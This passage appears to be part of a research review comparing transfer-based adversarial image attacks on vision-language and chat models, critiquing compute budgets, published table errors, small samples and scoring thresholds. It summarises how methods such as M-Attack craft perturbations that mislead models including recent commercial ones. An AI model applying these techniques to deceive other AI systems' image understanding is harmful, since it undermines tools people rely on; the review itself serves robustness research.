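| CLIP, transformer | 0.56 | 1.45 | 1.02 | 1.85 | 1.81 |
| CLIP, convolutional | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

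DRA's image attack takes 2.3 to 2.6 times as long as SGA's on every source model. The ratio of total times is lower for CLIP because the caption attack, which takes about as long in both methods, makes up more of the total there. On CLIP, DRA's new caption rule seems to bring most of the gain while adding almost no time.

Other attacks use even more gradients. LSSA computes at least 200 per image, from 20 shuffled copies in each of ten steps, and SADCA computes 500, from ten crops in each of 50 steps. In the main comparisons by Gao, Jia and Liu and their colleagues, SGA runs with its usual settings, so it always computes fewer gradients than the method that beats it.

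SGA also improves with more computation. Lu and colleagues tried an extra round, which doubled SGA's computation and gave about two thirds of DRA's gain from ALBEF to TCL at 2/255. However, this is only one pair of models, and the extra round also reworks the caption.

More gradients don't always help, though, and their variety seems to matter more than their number. SGA did no better with seven scales than with five, and DRA does about as well with three samples per step (77 gradients) as with seven (113 gradients).

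Computation also can't easily explain SA-AET's lead. In Li and colleagues' tests with SIA's block transformations, SA-AET averaged 64.4% with ten steps, while SGA averaged 59.2% with 50. If SIA multiplies the work equally for both, SGA computed more than twice as many gradients. Some of SA-AET's lead in these tests may come from choosing a better word.

A version of DRA that drew one random sample per step would need no trial steps. It would compute 5 + 9 × 5 = 50 gradients, as many as SGA. If both used the same caption attack, comparing them would isolate the effect of sampling.

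### Why the papers can't rank ScMix against DRA

The ETU paper by Zhang and colleagues tests ScMix under very different conditions from those for DRA.

| Setting | ETU with ScMix | DRA |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | One for all images | A new one for each image |
| Budget | 12/255 | 8/255 |
| Iterations | 100 | 10 |
| Step size | 0.15/255 | 2/255 |
| Caption | Unchanged | One word changed |

When attacks built on CLIP's ViT-B/16 are transferred to its ResNet-101 version, ETU succeeds on 52.49% of Flickr30K text-retrieval queries and DRA on 64.88%. But DRA also changes one word of the text, which succeeds on 30.40% of queries even when the image is left unchanged. ETU doesn't change the text, but it has a larger budget.

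The basic versions of the two attacks already differ by 23 points. ETU's first loss term, without ScMix or the local step, succeeds on 35.89% of the same queries, while PGD at 8/255 succeeds on 13.03%. Neither uses mixing or trajectory sampling, and neither changes the caption, so the gap must come from the budget, the number of steps, the loss and the use of a universal perturbation. It is larger than the 16.6 points that ScMix and the local step together add.

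The MAA test is a better guide for per-image attacks, and ScMix did far worse than random resizing in it. DRA beats SGA, which already includes resizing, so DRA is probably a better choice than ScMix for attacking one image at a time. A direct test would replace DRA's samples with ScMix blends and keep the rest of the attack unchanged.

### Errors in the published tables

Several tables contain figures that seem to come from the wrong row or dataset. Most of these affect older baselines, but Gao and colleagues copied their word-only figures for MSCOCO from Flickr30K, which changes how large the image's contribution looks. In image retrieval, subtracting the copied 43.17% from SGA's 69.71% gives 26.5 points for the rest of the attack, while subtracting the corrected 52.28% gives 17.4.

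The ETU paper reports identical Flickr30K results on TCL for two source models, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. All ten R@1 rates match, across five attacks and both retrieval directions. The ResNet-50 column is more likely to be the copy, because with that source the reported text-retrieval success rate of full ETU is 18.55% on TCL but only 5.42% on ALBEF, whereas on MSCOCO the two rates are close, at 20.97% and 17.99%. If the ResNet-50 column is the copy, the ViT-B/16 results discussed earlier are unaffected.

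The ETU paper may also explain the repeated rates in the MAA tables. It reports the same pair, 94.13% and 96.78%, for a simple universal attack on its own source model, ResNet-50. The same group wrote both papers, so the figures may be left over from a reused table.

Jia and colleagues' MSCOCO table also has the faulty Co-Attack rows mentioned earlier, one of which is a copy of the Flickr30K row. The ALBEF row, whose columns look swapped, is probably in the wrong place, because it matches the row Gao and colleagues give for TCL.

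The papers also contain smaller errors. Gao and colleagues report that Co-Attack, transferred from TCL to ALBEF, has a text-retrieval attack success rate of 27.45% at R@5 and 60.36% at R@10. The R@10 rate can't exceed the R@5 rate, because a correct caption missing from the top ten is also missing from the top five. The 60.36% figure is the image-retrieval rate at R@1. Liu and colleagues report 53.25% for a Sep-Attack result that Gao and colleagues report as 23.25%.

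None of these errors affects the rows for SGA, DRA or SA-AET, so the main comparisons still hold, but they make small differences between older baselines hard to trust.

### What each method had to beat

The table covers tests on vision-language models. A "controlled" comparison keeps the rest of the attack the same, although the number of gradients may differ.

| Method | Compared with | Controlled? | Did it beat resizing? |
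|---|---|---|---|
| Admix and ScMix in ETU | SGA's scaling | Yes | Yes, but scaling did worse than no augmentation |
| ScMix in HRA | SGA-based rescaling | Yes | Yes, on every target |
| ScMix in MAA | DIM | Yes | No, it was 15 to 25 points behind |
| SA-Attack | SGA | No, it also changes the captions | By about 2 points |
| DRA | SGA | No, it also changes the caption rule | By about 7 points, partly from the word |
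| SA-AET | SGA and DRA | Partly, for the choice of sub-triangle | By about 14 points, partly from the word |
| Local shuffling in LSSA | The same attack without shuffling | Yes, but with more gradients | By about 5 points on TCL and 1 to 2 on CLIP |
| Sliding crops in MAA | DIM | Yes | Yes, by 5 to 12 points |
| SIA and BSR with SADCA's loss | DIM | Yes | Clearly from CLIP, by little or nothing from ALBEF |
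| SADCA's own module | DIM | No, it also joins captions | Yes, from every source |
| GLEAM and *Transform to Transfer* | Complete earlier attacks | No | Yes, as complete attacks |

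## Tests on captioning models and chat models

A captioning model receives an image and writes a description of it. The attacker has no caption to alter, so captioning scores measure the effect of the image perturbation alone. The same is true when a chat model describes an image.

### Captioning

CIDEr, a common score for captions, compares the words and short phrases in a generated caption with those in several human captions of the same image. Phrases that are rare in the dataset carry more weight, so matching "red helmet" counts for more than matching "a man". The score can exceed 100. A lower score means the attack did more damage.

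Gao et al. and Jia et al. made adversarial images on ALBEF and had BLIP caption them. Liu et al. used the same two models to test LSSA. All three papers use MSCOCO and report a CIDEr score of 133.3 for clean images. The budgets in the table come from each paper's main experiments.

| Attack | Budget | CIDEr | Fall from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 2/255 | 125.5 | 7.8 |
| SGA | 2/255 | 116.0 | 17.3 |
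| LSSA | 2/255 | 108.7 | 24.6 |
| SGA | 8/255 | 91.4 | 41.9 |
| DRA | 8/255 | 88.3 | 45.0 |
| SA-AET | 8/255 | 65.7 | 67.6 |

On captioning, DRA does only 7% more damage than SGA. In text retrieval from ALBEF to CLIP, it led SGA by almost ten points, but much of that lead seemed to come from choosing a better word for the altered caption. The captioning result fits that explanation, because BLIP never receives the altered caption.

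SA-AET's images do 50% more damage to BLIP than DRA's. This test doesn't separate the effect of sampling near the clean image from that of the caption projection. SGA, DRA and SA-AET rank in the same order on the other four caption scores in the papers.

BLIP is a fairly easy target for images made on ALBEF. The two models share a lead author and have similar components, so this test is probably more like a transfer from ALBEF to TCL than from ALBEF to CLIP.

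An average CIDEr score also doesn't show how many captions are wrong. SA-AET's score of 65.7, about half the clean score, could mean that BLIP captioned half the images correctly and gave the rest unrelated captions, or that it lost some detail in every caption.

In the ETU tests, the source model is less similar to the target model. Zhang and colleagues made each universal perturbation on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP using Flickr30K, then tested it on BLIP using MSCOCO.

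| Version of the attack | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 131.4 |
| Pushing away from the clean image only | 122.3 |
| Pushing away from the caption as well (L₁) | 118.1 |
| L₁ with ScMix | 119.4 |
| L₁ with the local step | 117.1 |
| Full ETU | 114.8 |

Image mixing (ScMix) slightly weakens the attack when used alone but slightly strengthens it when combined with the local step, as the combination also did in retrieval on ALBEF and TCL. Zhang and colleagues conclude that every component helps, but the result for ScMix alone doesn't support this.

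The total gain from L₁ to full ETU is 3.3 points. Adding the caption to the loss, which involves no mixing, gained 4.2 points. The paper doesn't test captioning with resizing in place of ScMix, so these results don't show whether mixing works better than plain input diversity.

### Visual grounding

The next table adds two test sets and a smaller budget to the earlier grounding results on RefCOCO+. It gives accuracy, so lower values again mean a stronger attack. RefCOCO+ phrases refer to people in test A and to other objects in test B.

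| Attack | Budget | Validation | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | none | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |
| SGA | 2/255 | 53.6 | 61.2 | 43.7 |
| LSSA | 2/255 | 49.0 | 53.6 | 41.0 |
| SGA | 8/255 | 50.56 | 57.42 | 40.66 |
| DRA | 8/255 | 49.70 | 56.32 | 40.54 |
| SA-AET | 8/255 | 47.44 | 53.27 | 38.58 |

Since ALBEF is both source and target in all of them, these tests show transfer between tasks more than transfer between models.

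SGA's transfer from retrieval to visual grounding is limited. It succeeds on 99.95% of text-retrieval queries against ALBEF on MSCOCO, but lowers validation accuracy by only 7.9 points on RefCOCO+, a grounding dataset that takes its images from MSCOCO. ALBEF grounds a phrase by ranking candidate regions, so some of its choices would be right by luck. The perturbation may also leave enough local detail to find an object even when it has moved the embedding of the whole image.

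LSSA lowers accuracy more at 2/255 than SGA does at 8/255 on two of the three sets. Its local shuffling may disturb details that grounding needs. However, Liu and colleagues describe their test examples as adversarial image-text pairs, so they may also have changed a word in the phrase. The fairer comparison is with SGA in Liu and colleagues' own tests, where LSSA lowers validation accuracy by 4.6 points more than SGA does.

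ETU's grounding test uses different models, with CLIP as the source and ALBEF as the target. Without the local step, adding ScMix to L₁ lowered validation accuracy in this test by only another 0.4 points.

### Why a chat model is a different target

A typical open chat model has three parts. An image encoder, often taken from CLIP or a similar model, turns the image into a list of embeddings, roughly one for each patch. A connector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted embeddings and the user's question as input and generates an answer one piece at a time. The companies behind closed models such as GPT-4 don't publish these details.

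CLIP ranks captions by their similarity to a single embedding of the image. If the correct caption has a similarity of 0.30 and the best wrong one has 0.29, a small change to the embedding is enough to reverse their order. A chat model doesn't rank a list of captions, and its language model can use all the image patches, so it may still recognise a dog from the patches that the attack has barely affected.

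The attack also has to remain effective after passing through the connector and the language model, neither of which is involved in an attack made on ALBEF or CLIP.

Scoring the model's answer is difficult because several different answers can be correct. If the reference caption is "a man on a moped", counting shared words would rank the wrong answer "a man on a horse" above the correct answer "a person riding a small motorbike". Researchers therefore use similarity scores, yes-or-no questions or another language model as a judge. The success rate can differ several-fold depending on which method they choose.

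### DRA and SA-AET on three chat models

Gao and colleagues chose 100 Flickr30K images at random and attacked them using ALBEF as the source model, with a budget of 16/255, twice that of their main experiments. They asked each chat model to describe the images, then ranked each description against 100 irrelevant texts by CLIP similarity. An attack succeeds at R@1 if the description doesn't rank first. Jia and colleagues later reported the same test with SA-AET added.

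| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SGA | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| DRA | 16 | 22 | 15 |
| SA-AET | 18 | 24 | 16 |

These are low rates for such a large budget. With SA-AET, at least three quarters of the descriptions still rank first on every model.

The bar for success is quite high, though, so the test counts mostly large errors. A description that gives the wrong colour for a shirt would still fit the image better than 100 texts about other things. The largest errors are rarer still. At R@10, where ten irrelevant texts must fit the image better than the description does, DRA succeeds on 4% of images with GPT-4, 9% with Claude 3 and 1% with Qwen-VL. SGA succeeds on 0%, 3% and 0%.

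Neither paper specifies whether CLIP compares the texts with the clean image or the adversarial one. It should be the clean image, because the perturbation could fool CLIP and make a correct description rank badly.

### What 100 images can show

With 100 images, each one changes the success rate by a whole percentage point. A success rate p measured on n images has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

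The standard error for DRA's 16% on GPT-4 is √(0.16 × 0.84 / 100), or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 24%.

SA-AET scores 18% on GPT-4, two points more than DRA. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 5.3 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. But the attacks may still differ substantially, since the results are also compatible with a true ten-point lead for SA-AET. Reliably detecting a true two-point difference would take about 5,500 images per attack.

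The gap between SGA's 6% and DRA's 16% is more informative. It is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be unusual if the attacks were equally good. If both attacks used the same images, the strength of the evidence depends on how many images fooled GPT-4 under both:

- If all six of SGA's successes are also among DRA's 16, DRA succeeds on ten further images and SGA on none. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time.
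- If the two attacks have no successes in common, the split is 16 to 6, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

Neither paper gives the overlap. The result on Qwen-VL is similar, but the four-point gap on Claude 3 is well within random variation. All three models apparently received the same images, so their results don't provide three times the evidence.

DRA therefore probably does better than SGA on at least some chat models. Neither attack can alter the prompt, so the improvement must come from the image. Gao and colleagues don't test which part of the image attack is responsible.

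SA-AET did 50% more damage than DRA in captioning, but led it by only one or two points on the chat models. Its advantage may shrink on models less similar to ALBEF, or the sample may be too small to show the advantage.

### Identical scores from different tests

All six scores for SGA and DRA are identical in the two papers, although the papers describe the test differently. Gao and colleagues appear to use 500 steps and ask the models to "Describe this image". Jia and colleagues use 100 steps and also limit the description to 50 words.

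That is very unlikely for two separate runs, because chat models usually vary their wording between runs even without the change in settings. Jia and colleagues probably copied the older scores, or one of the papers describes the settings incorrectly.

If they copied the other attacks' scores and reran only SA-AET, then SA-AET used a different number of steps and a different prompt from those attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 3 may also have been updated between the tests. Any of these differences could change the scores by more than two points.

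### Yes-or-no questions in the LSSA tests

Liu and colleagues tested LSSA on four open models using Flickr30K, again with ALBEF as the source. They asked each model whether the picture showed what a caption described. The table gives the published attack success rates.

| Chat model | No attack | Co-Attack | SGA | LSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.84 | 19.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
| VisualGLM | 0.68 | 10.38 | 10.72 | 11.52 |
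| MiniGPT-4 | 0.92 | 25.80 | 25.54 | 27.56 |
| PandaGPT | 0.86 | 19.06 | 19.52 | 20.72 |

A yes-or-no answer is easy to score, but the changed word may again make the score misleading. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the question contained the original caption or the altered one. Suppose the attack changes the caption "a dog on a beach" to "a cat on a beach". If the question contained the altered caption, a model that answered "no" would be right, but the test would count its answer as a successful attack.

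The scores suggest that this may have happened. SGA is much stronger than Co-Attack in retrieval, with about three times its success rate from ALBEF to TCL. On these four chat models, the two attacks score within 0.7 points of each other, and Co-Attack does slightly better on MiniGPT-4. If the image perturbation caused most of the errors, SGA should have had a clear lead. Both attacks change a word, which would explain their similar scores.

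LSSA beats SGA on all four models, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The paper doesn't state the number of questions, but 15 of the 16 rates are multiples of 0.02%, which would fit 5,000 questions, one for each caption in the Flickr30K test set. With that many independent questions, the standard error of the difference on BLIP-2, where LSSA leads by 1.2 points, would be about 0.8 points. The uncertainty would be larger in practice because five questions would share each image.

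The test also uses only matching captions. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score perfectly on clean images, so the low error rates without an attack don't show that the models carefully checked the captions against the images.

### Comparing an answer with the clean answer

The MAA paper avoids this problem by comparing a model's free-text answers to clean and adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2, using CLIP to measure how similar the two answers were. Lower similarity means the attack changed the answer more.

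Even unrelated answers have a similarity above zero on this scale, so Zhang and colleagues shuffled the answers at random to find a reference level. It averages 0.41 in one set of tests and 0.44 in the other. Answers under Co-Attack average 0.81 and 0.83, so they remain much closer to the clean answers than to unrelated ones.

A chat model can also word its answer differently when it receives the same image twice. The best test would measure that variation too, by comparing two answers to the clean image. Co-Attack's score of 0.81 would show a real change if those two answers had a similarity of 0.98, but almost no change beyond the normal variation if their similarity was 0.83.

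### M-Attack and the chosen target image

Attacks designed for chat models reach much higher success rates, but they have a different aim. The attacks described so far push an image away from its correct meaning. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. It tries to make a chat model describe a specific different picture, called the target image. They are not the Li and colleagues who wrote the SADCA paper.

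At each step, M-Attack enlarges a random crop of the adversarial image and moves the crop's embedding towards that of the target image or a crop of the target. It averages the result over several source models. Li and colleagues report success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1.

We can't compare M-Attack's result with SA-AET's 18% on GPT-4 because M-Attack crops the image, uses several source models and a target image, and measures success differently. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

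The target image lets the attack match images with images. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found this works better than matching an image with text. The target also gives the attack one consistent direction. An attack that only pushes away from the correct caption can move in many directions, and those that cause errors in ALBEF may have no effect on GPT-4.

### Does cropping help?

Li and colleagues compared cropping with matching the whole adversarial image to the whole target image. Whole-image matching gave the highest similarity on the source models and the lowest success rate on the chat models.

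The attack that fits the source models best transfers worst, which is better evidence of overfitting than the usual gap between source and target success rates. But part of the result follows from the similarity measure, which compares whole images. Whole-image matching optimises exactly that, so it should score highest even if cropping did nothing to prevent overfitting. The difference in success on chat models doesn't have this problem.

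In this comparison, cropping beats using the image unchanged. No version randomly resizes and pads the whole image, so the comparison doesn't test whether cropping also beats plain input diversity. The closest evidence is the retrieval test in the MAA paper, where sliding crops beat DIM by 5 to 12 points.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, examined why crops have such a strong effect. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of two crops within their overlap. For vision transformers, the similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap was less than 80% of the crops' union. In M-Attack, where the target crop also changes at each step, the similarity between successive gradients was close to zero.

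They attribute this to the fixed grid a transformer uses to divide an image into patches. Moving the image by a few pixels changes the content of every patch, which changes the gradient everywhere. The gradients of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed much more consistent when the crops overlapped heavily.

On a transformer, a small change in position produces an almost entirely new gradient, which could explain the earlier finding that MAA gained much more from sliding its crop window than from enlarging the image.

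A new gradient is useful only if part of it would also work on other models. Zhao and colleagues treat each crop's gradient as a shared direction plus a part specific to that crop. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of several crops at each step, which keeps the shared direction and shrinks the rest. If two single gradients have a similarity of s, and the crops are independent, then two averages of K gradients have a similarity of roughly

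K · s / ( 1 + (K − 1) · s )

With s = 0.02 and K = 12, for example, this gives 0.24 / 1.22, or about 0.2. Zhao and colleagues measured a similarity of around 0.2 for M-Attack-V2, although their other changes may have contributed to it.

The formula also shows why extra samples eventually stop helping. Going from one crop to 12 raises the similarity from 0.02 to 0.2, but reaching 0.8 would take about 200 crops. The similarity measures only how consistent the gradients are on the source models, and a very consistent gradient could still fail to transfer.

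### The effect of the scoring threshold

Many of the newer papers score an answer by its similarity to a description of the target image. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares the answer to the adversarial image with the answer to the target image, or with a reference caption if one is available. The attack succeeds if the similarity is above a set threshold.

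The choice of threshold matters a great deal. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) scores M-Attack on six closed models at two thresholds. (An MLLM, or "multimodal large language model", here means a chat model.) The average similarities are the same at both thresholds, so the answers must be too.

| Closed model | Success at 0.8 | Success at 0.9 |
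|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 2.0 |

The average falls from 10.1% to 2.0%. Both figures are far below the 90% in the original M-Attack paper, but the models, images and scoring rules differ, so the gap doesn't mean the original result was wrong.

Li and colleagues also count how many of the target image's keywords appear in the model's answer, a measure they consider more objective than a similarity score. Someone still has to choose the keywords and decide how many must match.

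Success also depends on whether the answer has to match a target. The *Multi-Paradigm* paper tests M-Attack both ways on four open chat models.

| Chat model | Describes the target image | Answer differs from the clean one |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.66 | 75.28 |
| InternVL3 | 13.80 | 35.36 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 13.36 | 38.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.48 | 21.02 |
| Average | 14.08 | 42.58 |

M-Attack succeeds three times as often when any sufficiently different answer counts as a success. LLaVA-1.5 is the most vulnerable of the four models in both columns. It is also the oldest, but its image encoder is probably a better explanation, because the encoder comes from CLIP and M-Attack's source models are versions of CLIP.

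Whether a vague answer counts as a success depends on which of the two definitions is used, because the attack has stopped the model from describing the original image properly but has not made it describe the target image. In failed attacks by three earlier methods, Li and colleagues counted the answers that described the image in terms such as "blurry" or "abstract". These made up 6% to 21% of the answers from GPT-4o, 11% to 29% from Claude 3.5 and 45% to 76% from Gemini 2.0. Gemini 2.0 would look much more vulnerable if these answers counted as successes.

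### More source models and other changes

Later attacks also use more source models, which makes it harder to attribute their gains to any one transformation. M-Attack uses three by default, M-Attack-V2 uses four, and PRAF-Attack, from the *Progressive Resolution Processing* paper, uses five, including two that aren't versions of CLIP.

At the 0.8 threshold, PRAF-Attack averages 30.5% on the six closed models, compared with 10.1% for M-Attack. This is a large gain, but PRAF-Attack also changes the image's resolution during the attack and the way it matches features. Testing any one part would require keeping the source models the same.

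*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) smooths the gradient by removing fine detail that may be specific to the source model. This is another way to reduce overfitting, but it uses no image mixing or trajectory sampling, so the paper's results provide little evidence about either.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) is closer to ETU because it uses a single perturbation for many images, meant to make a chat model describe the same target whatever the original image shows. On images not used to make the perturbation, the attack beats the strongest earlier universal attack by 23.7 points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. Testing on new images is stricter than ETU's main Flickr30K test. But the gains come from changes to how the attack matches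 the target and to the perturbation's starting point, so they aren't evidence for ScMix.

### Tests on current models

Most of the chat models in these papers are old. The table lists the models by attack, with their release dates.

| Attack tested | Chat models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| DRA, SA-AET | GPT-4, Qwen-VL, Claude 3 | March 2023, August 2023, March 2024 |
| LSSA | BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, VisualGLM, PandaGPT | January to May 2023 |
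| MAA | MiniGPT-4, Llama 3.2 | April 2023, September 2024 |
| M-Attack, original tests | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 | May 2024 to February 2025 |
| M-Attack, later tests on open models | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, GLM-4.1V-Thinking | October 2023 to July 2025 |
| Frequency-domain attack | 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash | By May 2026 |
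| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 | By October 2026 |

M-Attack-V2 is the only attack here with results on the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues first released their paper in February 2026, and both models came out that September, so these results must come from a later revision.

| Attack | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
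|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 85 | 40 | 40 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 97 | 60 | 61 |

Attacks developed on openly available models clearly still transfer to current chat models, but the gains of 12 to 21 points come from several changes made together. M-Attack-V2 averages over more crops, adds images similar to the target, accumulates gradients from earlier steps and uses a different set of source models. M-Attack already crops the image, so comparing the two doesn't test cropping against resizing.

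These papers report no results for DRA or SA-AET on chat models newer than Claude 3, and the ETU paper tests no chat models. A useful test on current models would take one attack, keep its source models, target image and scoring rule fixed, and compare random resizing, crops, ScMix blends and samples from the evolution triangle. It would also need far more than 100 images.
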